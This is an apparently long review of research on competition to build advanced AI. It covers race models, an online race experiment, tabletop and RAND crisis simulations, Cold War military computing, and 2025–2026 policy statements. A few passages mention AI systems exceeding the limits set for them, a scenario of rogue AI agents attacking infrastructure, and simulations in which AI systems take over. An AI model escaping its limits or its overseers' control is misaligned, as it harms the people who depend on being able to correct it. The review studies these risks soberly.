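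When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that building it causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 10. The expected value of reaching AGI is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −6, because the catastrophe would hit it too. If the firm joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect −4. Joining is therefore better, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

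The model also bears on a common proposal to limit AI companies' computing power. In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend part of the money on precautions, but more dangerous when there are many. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

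Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety researchers learn more each month, so a slower takeoff lets them learn more before the most dangerous systems arrive.

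| Case | Length of takeoff, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, no commercial reward for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common limit on research | 69 | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 15 | 81% |

Gan explains the difference by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger for a company to accept the delay. Under a common limit, the companies together would accept it if cumulative risk fell by at least 0.25 per cent that month, to make up for getting their profits later. A company in a race would require a fall of 8.3 per cent. About 0.5 percentage points of the gap arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because delay would lower its chance of winning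 the market.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the reward for arriving early until the model's companies raced at that speed. The model therefore isn't evidence that commercial rewards drive real companies. The common limit would also cut research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, almost stopping it completely. The limit looks attractive partly because the calculation leaves out everything customers would gain from better AI.

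In the model, safer technology leads to more risk-taking. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to their old speed. Instead they move faster, which raises the risk to 66 per cent and cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to leave the speed of the race unchanged, because it requires audits but doesn't limit speed.

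Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors say in the UChicago Harris article that if one company convincingly promises restraint, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize, and small steps toward restraint by one company can make its rivals speed up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may release products too early in order to be first, or may hold back, even without any promise, to learn from a rival's mistakes.

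### Slowing down together

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower pace if everyone else slowed down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them and ask why two companies with this preference might keep going. In the paper's model, developing the technology is dangerous but using existing technology is not, and a company that stops developing can't start again.

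A company stops work when the danger of continuing outweighs the profit. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent but carry a 2 per cent chance of ending them, it continues. Once the gain has fallen to 2 per cent, it stops, provided its rival is not advancing. When companies can see each other stop, they never go beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and have no reason to continue.

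When news travels slowly enough, both companies may race forever, and disaster becomes certain. Trust also matters. If each company thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop, it never stops either. If trust is high, two sensible companies almost always stop. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

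Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote a second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after Amodei's call for pacing that September. Unlike in the first model, companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of it. A company's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

If both companies slow to the speed of safety research, each loses some growth, but its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A company that slows down alone loses more. When the danger is too small to justify even the loss from slowing together, the companies race. When it is large enough to justify the loss from slowing alone, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so racing can't last. In between, racing and slowing down together are both stable, and which one happens depends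 on what each company expects the other to do.

In one of the paper's examples of the middle case, both companies would do better by pacing. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. This loss of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the leader racing.

Companies often have stronger models than the public has seen. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, the longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and beyond a certain delay pacing breaks down. The 2013 finding that knowledge is dangerous seems to conflict with this because teams in that model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what they see. Openness is more useful when companies can watch each other and adjust. An agreement on pacing would need this kind of openness, so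 the newer result is more relevant to judging one.

### Could a moratorium serve a country's own interest?

Fudenberg and Koh think their September model might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries directly, with two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The researchers assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1, and their main variable is the harm from a catastrophe relative to that benefit.

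This example uses invented odds and is not the paper's own calculation. Two equal states each have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 95 per cent of the time. Losing has a payoff of zero, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C.

If the rival is pausing, a state that also pauses has an expected payoff of 0.5. If it races instead, its expected payoff is 0.95 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is better when C is above about 2.2, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be.

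If the rival is racing, a state can expect 0.425 − 0.15C by racing too and 0.05 − 0.1425C by pausing. Pausing is now better only when C is above 50, because it hardly lowers the risk of a catastrophe that the rival could cause anyway.

These two states always race when C is below 2.2, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is above 50, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between 2.2 and 50, each will pause if it expects the other to (Trust). They also find a further possibility when one state is well ahead, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

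The lower threshold in the illustration also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. It falls from 2.2 to about 1.2 if the loser still gets 30 per cent of what a safe winner gets. A government therefore makes a joint pause easier to reach if it persuades its rival that losing would be tolerable.

The paper counters the claim that a moratorium is always against a country's interest, but the present rivalry may not meet its conditions. It cites polls and open letters as evidence that people increasingly fear a catastrophe, but those don't measure what American or Chinese leaders believe. It also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which may make pausing look better than it is. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet gone through peer review.

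RAND built its own model of governments weighing the benefits of being first to AGI against the dangers, and concluded that their incentives will probably continue to favour speed. It acknowledged that the model leaves out much of the real situation. The two models are compatible, because in both of them leaders race if they think a catastrophe is unlikely or bearable.

### Does a lead buy safety?

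People who favour racing often argue that it helps safety. They say a country has time to stop and test its systems only if it is far ahead of its rivals, so it should move fast now to build a lead that it can later use to work on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which opposes this view, reports a stronger version from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the first country to lead gains advantages that compound until nobody can catch up.

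The simple race model supports part of this argument. At an enmity of 0.5, widening the capability gap from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 1. But in that model, teams have their capability before they make any choices. If a country has to skip precautions to build its lead, it takes on risk now in exchange for safety later, and the formula doesn't show whether this is worthwhile.

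Developers also have to be able to use the lead. An American company seven months ahead of every Chinese one may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and would then have little room to slow down. A lead over China improves safety only if the American companies agree to slow down together, or the government makes them.

A leader might also be unwilling to give up its lead for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a leader that is only slightly ahead of safety research may pause to let it catch up, even though its rival catches up too. If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting. A country that rushes to gain a lead may therefore get so far ahead of its own safety research that it no longer has a reason to stop.

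Finally, slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to make systems safer. When Gan assumed that researchers learn nothing during a delay, slowing down only increased the danger, because people spent more time living with risky systems. This is a problem both for supporters of pacing and for those who want a lead first, since both assume that researchers could use the extra months well. The argument for building a lead also assumes that the rival won't speed up in response and that a large lead won't make it desperate.

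Some philosophers object to racing even if it would produce a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons. At most one country can win, and it might be the rival. The race itself could start a war. People could also lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins.

An AI race could lead to war even if no one builds superintelligence. A government that fears a rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is wrong. Each side might also misjudge the other's AI and expect to win. A government falling behind might let a computer decide when to launch its weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure and leave a country without a nuclear deterrent. If he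 is right, both the fear of losing the race and the hope of winning it are exaggerated.

The argument about control is the strongest reply to those who think losing would be bad enough to justify almost any risk. If an uncontrolled system would be as bad for the winner as for the loser, a country can't protect itself by building one first. This argument depends on how likely loss of control is. Someone can consistently favour racing if they think the risk is one in a thousand, but that is much harder if they accept the 15 per cent in the moratorium paper. The philosopher Leonard Dung is an author of both papers, so they don't independently support each other.

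### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing, or knows how much speed a company gains by dropping a particular test, so the numbers in these models are examples. The direction of an effect can be useful, but even that may change with the assumptions, as it did when Emery and colleagues added luck to the race.

Many of the models also have more than one stable outcome. In the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the same two companies could race forever or pace forever. The model doesn't determine which, because the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Speeches, summits and personal trust, which the equations leave out, might decide it.

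Governments also contain groups with different aims, while these models treat each government as a single player. In the simple formula, a leader becomes more careful when it learns that its rival is further behind than it thought. But when the missile gap turned out to favour the United States, the Kennedy administration kept building missiles for other reasons. No model of two rational rivals would have predicted that decision from the size of the gap.

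## Laboratory experiments and policy simulations

Mathematical models of AI races depend on assumptions about how competitors behave. Researchers can check some of these assumptions by paying people to play a simulated race, or by asking officials and experts to act out a crisis. Unlike survey experiments, which measure what people say after reading a message, these games require people to make choices and deal with the effects of their opponents' choices.

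### An online race for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company racing for "technological supremacy", and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. The rules were:

- A Safe choice moves the player 1 step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
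- If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a 20 per cent chance that it ends.
- The player who has moved furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.
- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

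Here is an invented game of five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60 per cent:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Points (Ana, Ben) | Position (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 6, 6.5 |

Ben wins by half a step, and as in the simplest mathematical models, that small lead wins him the whole prize. He has 108.4 points, but because he chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, he has a 36 per cent chance of losing them all, so his expected earnings are about 69 points. Ana keeps her 6.6 points, worth 13 pence. If Ben had chosen Safe in the last round, they would have tied, and each could have expected about 43 points.

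A race lasts nine rounds on average, and two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. At the lowest risk, both players do slightly better if they always choose Unsafe. Only the two riskier versions resemble the AI race people fear, in which each competitor is tempted to make choices that leave both worse off.

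### The predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected participants to make fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and participants' general attitude to risk to predict how they played.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both versions. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

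The researchers then added a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages are clear. But the comparison is weak because the researchers ran the versions at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk no longer made a significant difference.

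### Copying and catching up

The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned after seeing that their predictions had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round, to estimate what made an Unsafe choice more likely. Their two most complete regressions differ only in whether they take account of a player's first choice:

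| Effect on choosing Unsafe | Ignoring the first choice | Including the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Being one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of being ahead if the player's own last choice was Unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

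A positive coefficient means Unsafe becomes more likely, and a p below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance. The first row is the stronger finding. Its coefficient of 0.640 nearly doubles the odds of Unsafe, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time does so about 65 per cent of the time after the opponent has chosen it. Even this finding depends on the method. The preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives a coefficient of 0.282 and narrowly misses significance.

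The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. After two Safe choices, a player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant, and in only one of the two regressions. If the player's own last choice was Unsafe, the effect changed sign. With the first choice included, −0.296 and +0.466 add up to +0.170, so players who were ahead became slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so this situation was not rare.

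The rules also make race position hard to interpret. An Unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player is behind exactly when they have chosen Unsafe less often than their opponent. Reckless people therefore tend to get ahead of cautious ones, which could hide a tendency to take risks when losing. In simpler regressions, where being ahead has the same effect whatever the players did last, players who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose Unsafe.

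Even if trailing players take more risks, they may not be acting out of fear. The loser of this race can't suffer a setback, and an Unsafe choice always earns more points in the round than a Safe one, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe at almost no risk. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player can even earn more points by staying behind. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind and can expect 16.6 points. Choosing Unsafe from the start would produce a tie and an expected 6.8 points. The researchers asked players afterwards to explain their choices in writing. Those answers would be better evidence of fear than the choices, but the researchers are leaving them out of the public data.

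The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it cannot show whether participants would have been more careful alone.

### A setback is not a disaster

A setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risks. If Ben loses his 108.4 points, Ana keeps her 6.6. People who worry about an AI race fear a disaster that would also harm the careful competitor and everyone outside the race.

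We can't tell from the experiment whether players would be more or less careful if they shared the disaster. They might be less careful, because a Safe choice would no longer protect them from an opponent's recklessness. But losing would no longer spare them from the disaster, so a trailing player would have a reason not to gamble, provided they had something to lose. Ana would hardly notice losing 13 pence, whereas the population of a country that came second in an AI race could lose everything.

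A better test would give each player a large sum at the start and have the winner's Unsafe choices put both players' earnings at risk. It could also include bystanders who earn money only if no disaster happens. Fernández Domingos and Han made risk private to isolate individual incentives, and they accept that this is a limitation of their design.

### Earlier contests

Economists have run contest experiments since the 1980s, mostly to study effort and gambling rather than safety. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in these experiments often take more risk when it improves their standing against others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. These findings support the idea that people who fall behind take more risks. They are weaker evidence that fear is the reason, because gambling is often sensible for someone who would otherwise lose.

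The results also vary with the rules of the contest, the contestants' sex and whether they won or lost earlier rounds. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who must announce how much they will try to lift. Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took less. If countries behave similarly, a country close behind the leader may be more dangerous than one far behind.

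Patent races are more like AI races. In 2002 Daniel Zizzo published an experiment in which competitors raced over many rounds without knowing how quickly their research would succeed. He studied how much they would invest in research, but not which precautions they would skip to go faster.

### Officials and experts in an imaginary crisis

In a policy simulation, people who know the subject play governments and laboratories. Intelligence Rising, one of the most widely played, is a tabletop game whose teams represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of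 Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, and the two teams came close to war.

Facilitators later reviewed 43 games played over four years. In their experience, races made the simulated world less stable, and cybersecurity strongly affected how AI developed. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Games almost never ended well unless rivals coordinated. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from the impressions of people who ran the games and helped design them.

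A moderator's own theory can easily end up as a simulation's result. The players in Paris chose the export ban, but the moderator decided its consequences. China responded to the real American export controls mainly by investing in its own chips. Another moderator could reasonably have had China build chip factories in the simulation too, and the players would then have faced a much calmer world. The real controls were never a total ban, however, so China's response to them doesn't prove the moderator wrong.

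A game's scoring can also create a race. In a similar game for participants in AI Safety Camp, a training programme, a player could win by staying three points ahead of everyone else for one round in military, cyber or soft power, or in budget. The person playing China started with five cyber points to America's four, and decided to build cyber power in secret. That was a good way to win under those rules, so the decision is weak evidence about China.

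The choice of scenario can matter as much as the rules. One person has described two exercises based on the work of the AI Futures Project. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AI systems won easily. The designers may have largely determined both results by choosing which government had these qualities, though two games with different players are weak evidence.

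RAND runs a more formal series in which the players act as the American president's senior national security advisers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players discuss options that their imaginary staff present. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis scenario that begins, much like the alarm of 1981, with a foreign programme. Intelligence agencies report that China will spend 200 billion dollars to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

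The players argued about whether the Chinese schedule and the company's claim were believable, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder Chinese work, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

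Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits the idea that fear of losing a race reduces caution. But Predd and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, and players who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more likely to believe that the advantage would last. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the same programme was British or Japanese, or that experts doubted the Chinese schedule.

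Other exercises in the series are less directly about a race. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs in which players had to work out who was behind an attack by rogue AI agents. They wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises, with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, about a pandemic that begins when an AI-designed virus is accidentally released. In both scenarios, the government has to understand a sudden emergency before it can respond, whereas officials had years to think during the Fifth Generation alarm.

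RAND's Rich Girven describes the exercises as a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. This is a fair description of what they show about American experts. More runs won't show how the Chinese government would react, because nobody in Two Moonshots plays that role.

### Can players stand in for states?

The small stakes are the most obvious objection to the online experiment, but perhaps not the most serious. The professional weightlifters, who were competing for large rewards, also took more risks when they were just behind. Players commonly copy an opponent's last move in many other repeated games, so the tendency to become reckless when an opponent does may be quite general.

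A larger problem is that the players saw their opponent's position and previous choices exactly. Governments have to estimate a rival's progress from published plans, intelligence and the claims of people who may want money. The players therefore could not have overestimated their rival, as Americans did over the missile gap. Researchers could add this uncertainty by hiding the opponent's position and having it reported by an adviser who earns more when the player chooses Unsafe.

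A single player also has no legislature, army or rival ministry to satisfy. Group exercises such as RAND's are closer to real policymaking, since the players have to debate a recommendation before making it. Some players have advised governments and may notice practical problems that a volunteer paid two pounds would miss. But they know that the crisis will be over in a few hours and that nobody will blame them for a war. They may also guess what the other players are like. The person who played China at AI Safety Camp expected the others to be kind and to want a happy ending, which a government cannot safely assume about its rival.

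Players in a simulation also don't have to win funding. The advisers in Two Moonshots wanted a way to check whether the foreign threat was real. DARPA's Robert Cooper had concluded from his own visit that Japan was far behind, but he still used the threat to promote his programme.

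## What happened to safety in two actual AI races

The most direct evidence on whether fear of a rival makes AI less safe comes from the decisions of DARPA's managers in the 1980s and of today's AI companies. Players in a simulation never have to rely on the systems they race to build, but DARPA's managers planned to use theirs in battle, and AI companies sell theirs to millions of people.

### The critics of Strategic Computing

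Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published a critical assessment of Strategic Computing in 1984, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) later printed it. All three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that began in 1981 among researchers worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) covers the group's history up to 1992. The critics knew DARPA well. Ornstein had helped build the first machines of the ARPANET, the agency's computer network, and had worked at the same Xerox laboratory as Lynn Conway, who rewrote the Strategic Computing plan in 1983.

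Their central objection was that an AI system, like any other computer system, may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee. War is full of such situations, because each side tries to surprise the other. They therefore opposed using AI for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They also feared that faster weapons would push governments to automate decisions that people had only minutes to make.

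*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a British essay of the period, made the same complaint about Europe, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact had both installed nuclear missiles within eight minutes' flying time of their targets. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. Officers had time to question the warning, and they doubted it partly because Khrushchev was in New York that week. They might not have had that time if the missiles had been eight minutes away and the response automated.

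DARPA's plan of October 1983 described much the same problem. In a then-recent war, one side's radar was supposed to follow any aircraft in view. The other side owned the same radar and found that it could beat it by having four aircraft approach together and then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers back home needed several days to write new software and fly it out.

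DARPA concluded the armed forces needed more adaptable computers, while the CPSR critics thought no computer would be adaptable enough. An expert system might have handled the four aircraft if someone had thought to write a rule for them, but in that case an ordinary program could have handled them too.

In the plan, DARPA said it hoped to launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. It acknowledged that commanders worried about what such machines would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly. In missile defence, it expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, and said that the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA's planners had therefore accepted both of the critics' premises, that people would be too slow and that the machines would face surprises.

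DARPA's promise to test its projects at a realistic scale only partly answered the criticism. Such a test can show whether an expert system with thousands of rules runs fast enough, but not what the system will do when an enemy tries something new. Exercises against inventive opponents would still catch some failures.

In 1985 the reporter Lloyd Schwartz quoted Pentagon testimony to Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. This was not a direct reply to CPSR, and it doesn't settle much, because someone with two minutes to decide may simply approve the computer's recommendation. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden had raised the possibility of a mistake by the president, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, suggested that technology might make such a mistake impossible. Biden said this had convinced him that he didn't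 want Cooper running the programme.

### Could anyone trust missile-defence software?

The most detailed technical objections came from David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the navy for years and did not oppose military work. In June 1985 he joined a panel on computing for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and resigned within the month. He explained why in a set of short essays (Parnas, 1985).

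He began with the difference between software and other engineering. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the loads in between, because a slightly heavier lorry strains it only slightly more. A program can work on one input and fail on a nearly identical one, and a large program has far too many possible states to test. Programmers make software dependable mainly by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. Nobody could use missile-defence software under real conditions before a nuclear war, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct it. Its designers would also have to guess what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like.

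Parnas then went through the methods that were supposed to help:

- **Artificial intelligence.** Rules collected from experts are incomplete and often contradict each other. Programmers add a new rule whenever the old ones fail, which makes the program hard to predict.
- **Automatic programming.** A computer can write a program only if someone first states exactly what the program should do, and this was the hard part.
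- **Mathematical proof.** A proof shows that a program does what its specification requires. It can't show that the specification suits a battle nobody has fought.

He also rejected the argument that SDI deserved money because it would produce good research even if the defence never worked. In his experience, military funding of software research was inefficient.

John McCarthy disagreed with colleagues who called the software impossible. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), he feared that they were engaging in wishful thinking. He admitted that computers had failed in the space programme, but crewed spacecraft had flown safely with them. The comparison is of limited help to SDI, because a missile defence would not have days to fix a fault. In April 1981 a timing fault between computers stopped the first space shuttle launch, and NASA fixed it and launched two days later.

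The panel that Parnas had left gave a better reply in December 1985. It accepted that one tightly coordinated system would be unmanageable, and proposed many weapons and sensors that could each work largely alone, so that a local error would not disable the rest. Such an imperfect defence might still stop many missiles, and an attacker who couldn't predict how many would get through might not attack. But Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which required a nearly perfect defence, and Parnas thought that was impossible.

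Some CPSR members worried more about a false alarm than about a failed defence. One member, who had helped build some of the first computers, wrote in a letter to the Los Angeles Times (*Weinberger and ‘Star Wars’*, 1985) that the group had studied whether a computer error could start a nuclear war and "found it quite possible".

### Did anyone come to harm?

Neither the autonomous vehicle nor the pilot's assistant ever entered service. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that SDI's missile shield "was never built". The navy did use its expert system for tracking which ships were ready, but navy staff had time to check the system's answers, and an error would not have fired a weapon.

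The lack of accidents is therefore weak evidence that Strategic Computing was safe, because its most dangerous machines never entered service. This was mainly because they didn't work well enough, but also because military customers were reluctant to adopt them.

Accidents with simpler systems, developed outside Strategic Computing, showed that the critics had identified real dangers. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but under time pressure the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. After about 100 hours of continuous use, a rounding error in the battery's clock had grown large enough to cause the failure. Corrected software arrived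 the next day, which illustrates Parnas's worry about software that nobody can correct during a battle.

Fear of Japan had little to do with these risks. It helped DARPA get funding, but Soviet missiles were the reason for automating decisions about nuclear war.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Parnas and his opponents disagreed partly about how reliable a defence had to be. Engineers call such a limit a risk threshold, the level below which people may accept a risk and above which someone must act. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are using a supposed arms race with China to set this threshold themselves and to allow too much risk.

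They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life, and a design target far below that. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public's representatives decide which to accept. Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union and believed Truman had been right to use the atomic bomb, so his caution didn't come from indifference to national security.

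Khlaaf and Myers West also think that lower standards could make the United States weaker, because unreliable AI in its weapons and infrastructure would give an enemy more to exploit. This is a good reply to the assumption that faster adoption always helps in a race. Their historical argument is less convincing, because the Cold War military did not always keep to the standards that Starr wanted for power stations. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. Khlaaf and Myers West also mostly document what people say about risk, and don't compare how carefully anyone tested a particular system before and after the race argument appeared.

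They also treat the danger of losing control of AI as speculative, but by the autumn of 2026 several developers had reported systems exceeding the limits set for them. If that danger is real, their question about who should choose the threshold is even more important. Roussel and colleagues assumed in their moratorium model that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that risk would be 1,500 times Starr's upper limit for a year. No legislature has voted to accept a risk close to that size.

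### When Americans gave a rival as the reason

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 differ in the rival involved and in how much anyone changed afterwards:

| Case | Rival | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China | Federal pressure against state AI laws |
| Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Any competitor with similar technology | An earlier promise to pause withdrawn |
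| Amodei's call for pacing, September 2026 | China and other American companies | Promises to admit outside evaluators |
| Trump and congressional leaders, September 2026 | China | No binding limits on developers |

The AI Action Plan treated regulation as an obstacle to winning the race. It recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. This changed government practice in the name of the race. But the plan did not tell any company to test less, and it called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

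Anthropic's revision of its safety policy is the clearest case of a developer lowering a written standard because of competition. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and published safety plans, which could make its work easier to check. The closest competitor to most of its models is another American company, so the revision is stronger evidence of the effects of competition within the American market than of rivalry with China.

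Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* reflects both foreign and domestic rivalry. Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows. China's foreign ministry called such talk fear-mongering, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A second Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes Amodei calling China's possible refusal to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. But he also asked American companies to coordinate. If China were the only concern, a company with a six-month lead could slow down for a few months by itself.

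The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators check its work from inside the company, and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These promises would tighten safety practice if the companies keep them. Neither company promised a particular speed.

American politicians, who mentioned China the most, changed the least. When asked that September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that guardrails were needed but said Congress would not lead on AI safety. Two days later he said that a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China, and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable but also to stay ahead.

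These statements probably made binding rules less likely in the short run, but China may not have been the main reason for the statements. In November Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That objection is about economic losses, and an American president could raise it even if China had no AI industry.

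### The companies that paused anyway

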